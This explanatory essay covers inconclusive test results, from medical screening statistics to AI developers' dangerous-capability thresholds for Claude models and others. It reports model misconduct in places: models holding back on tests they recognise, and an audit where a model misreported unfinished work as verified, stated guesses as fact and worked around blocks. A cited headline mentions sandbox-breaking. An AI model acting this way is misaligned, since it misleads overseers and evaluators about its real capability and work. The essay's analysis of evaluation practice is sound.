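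The expert may be right about all four, but the procedure is biased because it can only raise the score. Suppose the expert also reviews the 160 patients the system caught and finds that eight didn't need a specialist. Sensitivity is then 152 out of 168, or 90.5%. If another review finds five sick patients among those whom both the system and the first expert had cleared, sensitivity falls to 152 out of 173, or 87.9%, which is below the mark again. The second review of Doctronic's renewals was also one-sided, because it covered only disputed cases.

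A fair review covers every case or a random sample, and the reviewers don't know what the system or the first expert decided. The hospital should also set the instructions and the method for settling disagreements before it sees the score. If two experts still disagree, it can calculate the score separately with each expert's answers. Passing with both is a much stronger result than passing with only one. If the system passes with only one expert's answers, testing more patients won't settle the result until the experts agree on what counts as sick.

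Organisations increasingly use a language model to grade another system's answers, which is cheap but adds a source of error. Lonkar proposes checking the grader against a trusted procedure, such as a panel of experts, on a separate sample. If the grader's scores show a 3-point improvement after an update, but overstate the improvement by 2 points on that sample, the best estimate is 1 point. This estimate includes the uncertainty of both measurements, so a small improvement may become inconclusive. Lonkar would repeat the check for every update, because an update can change the style of the answers in ways that raise the grader's scores. The corrected result still depends on the quality of the experts' judgements.

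### What an inconclusive result can justify

More testing makes sense if the result could change what the hospital does. The difference between 89% and 91% sensitivity is about four missed patients per 1,000 people screened. If doctors would keep reading the negative results at either figure, the hospital has no reason to screen thousands more people to find out which is right. If passing would free two full-time specialists, the extra testing may well be worth its cost.

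Another option is to use the system only where the evidence is stronger. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed patients had scores just below the operating threshold, along with 185 healthy patients. The hospital could send those 200 people to a doctor and let the system clear the other 600. The system would then clear five sick patients instead of 20. Of the 180 sick patients, 175 (97%, with a lower bound of about 94%) would reach a doctor or specialist, so this arrangement would pass. But the hospital would have chosen the new cut-off after seeing where the errors were, so it would first have to confirm the result on new patients.

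Keeping human review is usually the best choice while testing continues, because it protects patients and produces new cases that include a doctor's answer. It is worthwhile only if the reviewers catch errors, which the hospital can check by planting some. The hospital should also set a date for the next decision. Without one, a temporary review can go on for years after the evidence is good enough to end it, or lapse because the reviewers have lost interest.

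Delaying deployment is the right response when an error could do irreversible harm and no reviewer could stop it in time. For example, a system that adjusts a drug infusion every few seconds shouldn't be deployed on a borderline result. But delay also harms patients who have no other care. At a clinic with no specialists and no other screening, a system with a sensitivity of 83.5%, the bottom of the interval, would still find about 150 of every 180 sick patients. All 180 would go undetected while the clinic waited for a better score.

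## How AI developers have handled inconclusive tests for dangerous capabilities

AI developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. A high score suggests that it could, so it is a reason for more caution, unlike a high score in the hospital examples, which counts towards less checking. To release the model with only ordinary safeguards, the developer has to rule the capability out. If the result is borderline, the developer has to decide whether to add safeguards before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

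A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger protection. Developers define the threshold in words, for example as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and then look for tests that approximate it. Nobody can ethically test such an ability directly, so even a precise score leaves doubt about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

These tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do, because they measure only what the testers got it to do. The score can be too low if the testers prompted the model poorly, or if the model refused or recognised the test and held back. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

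### Safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not concluded that the model required them. Its policy required ASL-3 once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The protections included classifiers (separate models that detect and block dangerous requests) and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic argued that acting early would also let it improve these defences through use.

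OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5's reasoning model in August. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model could do this, but it treated both as High and turned on the matching safeguards. A "High" label on an OpenAI model may therefore simply mean that the company couldn't rule the ability out.

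Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers critical, like the safety buffers described earlier. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later reached the alert threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, and the company again took precautions without concluding that the model had reached the critical level.

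Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a three-zone scheme in July 2025. Models below a "yellow line" can go into routine use, those between the yellow and red lines need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those above the red line require a halt. None of the models in the laboratory's first assessment crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Borderline results still occur under this scheme, but many of them are less harmful to misread. Misreading a result near the yellow line leads to too many or too few safeguards rather than a needless halt or a catastrophe.

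### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

By early 2026, some models were scoring too high for the tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes this problem for its AI research threshold. A model would cross that threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

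Anthropic had set scores on automated tests below which it could easily rule out that a model was able to do a researcher's work. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, so the tests could no longer rule this out. They also didn't show that the model had this ability, because they consisted mostly of short tasks, whereas a researcher has to pursue a project for weeks, notice when it is going wrong and work with colleagues.

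Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with the tools available then or expected soon. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

A unanimous survey of 16 employees is weak evidence even about what the staff think. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, up to 17% of similar employees might have disagreed. The larger problem is that they all work for the company that wants to release the model and may share the same blind spots, and surveying more of them would not fix that.

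The answer also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and keep track of long tasks. In one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic accepted that models with very good scaffolds might be close to the threshold, and some of the 16 thought this was already true of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic prepared such a report anyway, as it had promised to do for models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement of the model's ability. This seems a good way to treat a borderline result when the extra safeguard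 takes little extra work, because being wrong about the threshold then matters less.

### A policy with fewer fixed triggers

Later in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, while the new one allows more flexible responses. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

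Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its models every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

A company that relies less on a yes-or-no verdict can still act when tests are inconclusive. It can, for example, add some protection at a 30% chance of danger and more at 60%, instead of doing nothing until someone declares the threshold crossed. But this flexibility also lets the company decide, after seeing the results, that a worrying score needs no response. Fixing a pass mark in advance is meant to prevent that.

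Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. By June 2026, a model would cross the AI research threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if there was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated research. The threshold no longer included the comparison with one entry-level researcher, which had made Opus 4.6 a difficult case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to both this threshold and the one for novel weapons since the previous report in February.

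Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives the old and new wording of the novel-weapons threshold.

| | Earlier wording | Wording from version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
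| How much damage the weapon could do | Far more than COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19 or more |

Anthropic calls this a clarification and believes its earlier decisions would stand under either version. The new wording is stricter about damage, since it also covers less destructive weapons, but looser about how much a model helps, since a model can greatly help a team without replacing a specialist. That difference mattered for the next frontier model.

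### Claude Mythos 5 and novel biological weapons

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) tested the model against two thresholds, one for known chemical and biological weapons and one for novel ones, and placed the burden of proof differently for each.

The automated results for known weapons were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic regarded a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.77 on one and 0.91 on the other. Anthropic still treated the model as having crossed the threshold for known weapons. Strong results from expert testers supported this decision, and Anthropic explains that it would have needed compelling evidence to decide otherwise. This resembles a guard band under which the developer must prove the model is safe.

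Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons but was near it, a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. The most worrying evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

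With so few teams, the ranking could easily be due to chance. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take both of the top places one time in five. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 that summer, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although the graders could not reliably tell which group had written which plans. Together, the exercises suggest that the model removes much of a specialist's advantage on this kind of task, but they can't establish whether any remains.

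However, expert testers found that the model rarely had an original idea and often went ahead with a plan even after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic considered these weaknesses the best reason to think the model could not replace a leading specialist. Anthropic also could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so some of the most relevant evidence was missing.

Anthropic still thought that Mythos 5 could speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of making a novel weapon. That arguably counts as "significant help" under the earlier wording, though the earlier threshold also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The rewording may therefore have affected the verdict on Mythos 5, even if it would not have changed any earlier verdict.

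Anthropic did not base its safeguards on the verdict alone, however. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restricted advanced biology research, because it thought the model might already match world-class experts in a few areas. The classifiers limit what the public can ask but don't protect the model from theft. Anthropic conceded that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model without them.

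*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, discusses such decisions below the threshold. It proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon. These levels would resemble Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line. A developer would know in advance, for instance, that a model matching specialists in one stage of the work calls for restrictions on that stage.

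Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports the same verdict on novel weapons "with some uncertainty", and the company kept the same biology safeguards. Anthropic also tested how well a version of the model without the usual safety training could run online influence campaigns. Its score was in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair reasons to distrust a high score, but if a low score would have counted as reassurance, the test could only have provided evidence that the model was safe.

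### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the doubling of research speed

The clearest borderline result came in November 2026. Under Anthropic's policy, AI causes a dramatic acceleration if it doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which put progress at an estimated 1.88 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was 2 or more in 32 of 100 recalculations.

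Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but said this was uncertain. thezvi objects that a company can't rule out a doubling when the interval includes a doubling. If those recalculations are about right, there was about a one-in-three chance that the pace had doubled. Under the rule for borderline results, which weighs each possible error by its likelihood and harm, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met if wrongly clearing the model was more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

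The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, while the 1.88 covers acceleration from any cause, which is a point in Anthropic's favour. If AI accounted for three-quarters of the increase, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.66 times the earlier rate. But that share is uncertain, which makes the result harder to interpret either way.

Outside evidence had appeared four days before the release. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya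 Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

The day after the release, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this determination rested on the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, while the earlier judgement concerned one current model. The two judgements can both be true, but someone who read only the system card on 9 November would have formed a very different impression from an investor who read the filing on 10 November.

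The episode also shows how late a test can detect a change. In June, Anthropic took Mythos 5's scores as evidence that progress was not speeding up further. By November, it thought a steeper trend fitted the scores better than the one-time jump it had described earlier, and METR dated the faster growth to October 2025. Anthropic warned investors that in the past it had noticed such accelerations only after they happened. An organisation in that position needs a safety buffer because the true figure may have been above 2 for months before an estimate clearly exceeds it.

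### Do the reports support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports mostly fail to support their claims. The companies publish strong scores on biology and hacking tests and then conclude that the model isn't too dangerous, usually without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. Readers can't tell what results would have changed it.

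thezvi makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2. The biology scores rose again, Anthropic decided again that they were not high enough, and nobody outside knew what would have been. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, finds that most of Anthropic's case on novel weapons depends on the weaknesses that human testers observed. Such observations can be good evidence, but a reader can't recalculate them as one can recalculate a test score.

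The case that Mythos 5 could not replace Anthropic's researchers has the same weakness. Anthropic collected mistakes from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of those uses (5%) the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. These are serious faults in a colleague, but without a count of the same faults among human engineers, it is hard to say how far the model fell short of them.

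Surveys can also miss important capabilities. If staff are asked whether a model can fully replace a researcher, they can all answer no even when it has transformed their work. In informal polls that METR used, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while capabilities were growing only about 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and much of the gap may be real, since faster researchers still have to wait for computers to finish experiments. But the gap shows that employees' sense of their own productivity is a poor guide to a company's overall pace.

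In the developers' defense, they took precautions in several of these cases without proof of danger, so an unconvincing verdict did not always come with weak safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much.

Developers can also reply that expert judgement is unavoidable. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the score can't distinguish a capable assistant from a dangerous one, and harder tests take time to build. Even with a perfect set of tests, someone would still have to judge whether success at planning means success in a laboratory.

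That is a reason to use judgement, but developers should still explain it. Before testing, a developer could write down which findings would change its mind, such as two generalist teams matching specialists on an unfamiliar problem. It could ask outside experts as well as its own staff, and publish the dissenting answers. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can do useful work with enough access. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, including some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Letting a regulator or auditor read the full version under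 a duty of secrecy would largely address both concerns.

### Erring towards safeguards or towards release

Unnecessary safeguards hinder people doing legitimate work. A vaccine researcher who asks about a virus, for example, may get an answer from a weaker model or no answer at all. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The company had evidently decided that most of the blocked requests were safe to allow. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust.

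Safeguards can also make a release possible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites them as the reason the company can offer Fable to everyone. Without the caution these safeguards add, most users might have had no access to the model.

The harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be much larger than the cost of the safeguards, but it is much less likely to occur. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that has crossed a biological threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being used in an attack that does $1 trillion of harm. Safeguards would prevent 80% of such attacks and cost users $100 million a year in lost work. If the model has crossed the threshold, the safeguards would prevent an average of $800 million of harm a year, so they are worth having if the chance that it has crossed is greater than 100 / 800, or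 one in eight.

On these figures, a developer should act long before it thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold. But if the chance of an attack were 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would save only $80 million a year and would not be worth their cost even if the developer were certain the model had crossed it. Because capability tests don't estimate the chance of an attack, people who agree on every test result can still disagree about the safeguards. That chance depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and what else they need.

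Developers also tend to find out sooner when safeguards are too strict than when they are too weak. Researchers complain within days about overly strict safeguards, and the developer can loosen them, as Anthropic did within about two months. But a developer may not learn that its safeguards are too weak until an attack happens, and it can't take back a weapon design or a stolen model. This favours starting with strict safeguards and relaxing them as evidence comes in. It also means developers will mostly face pressure to relax them, since blocked customers complain and nobody can show that an attack was prevented.
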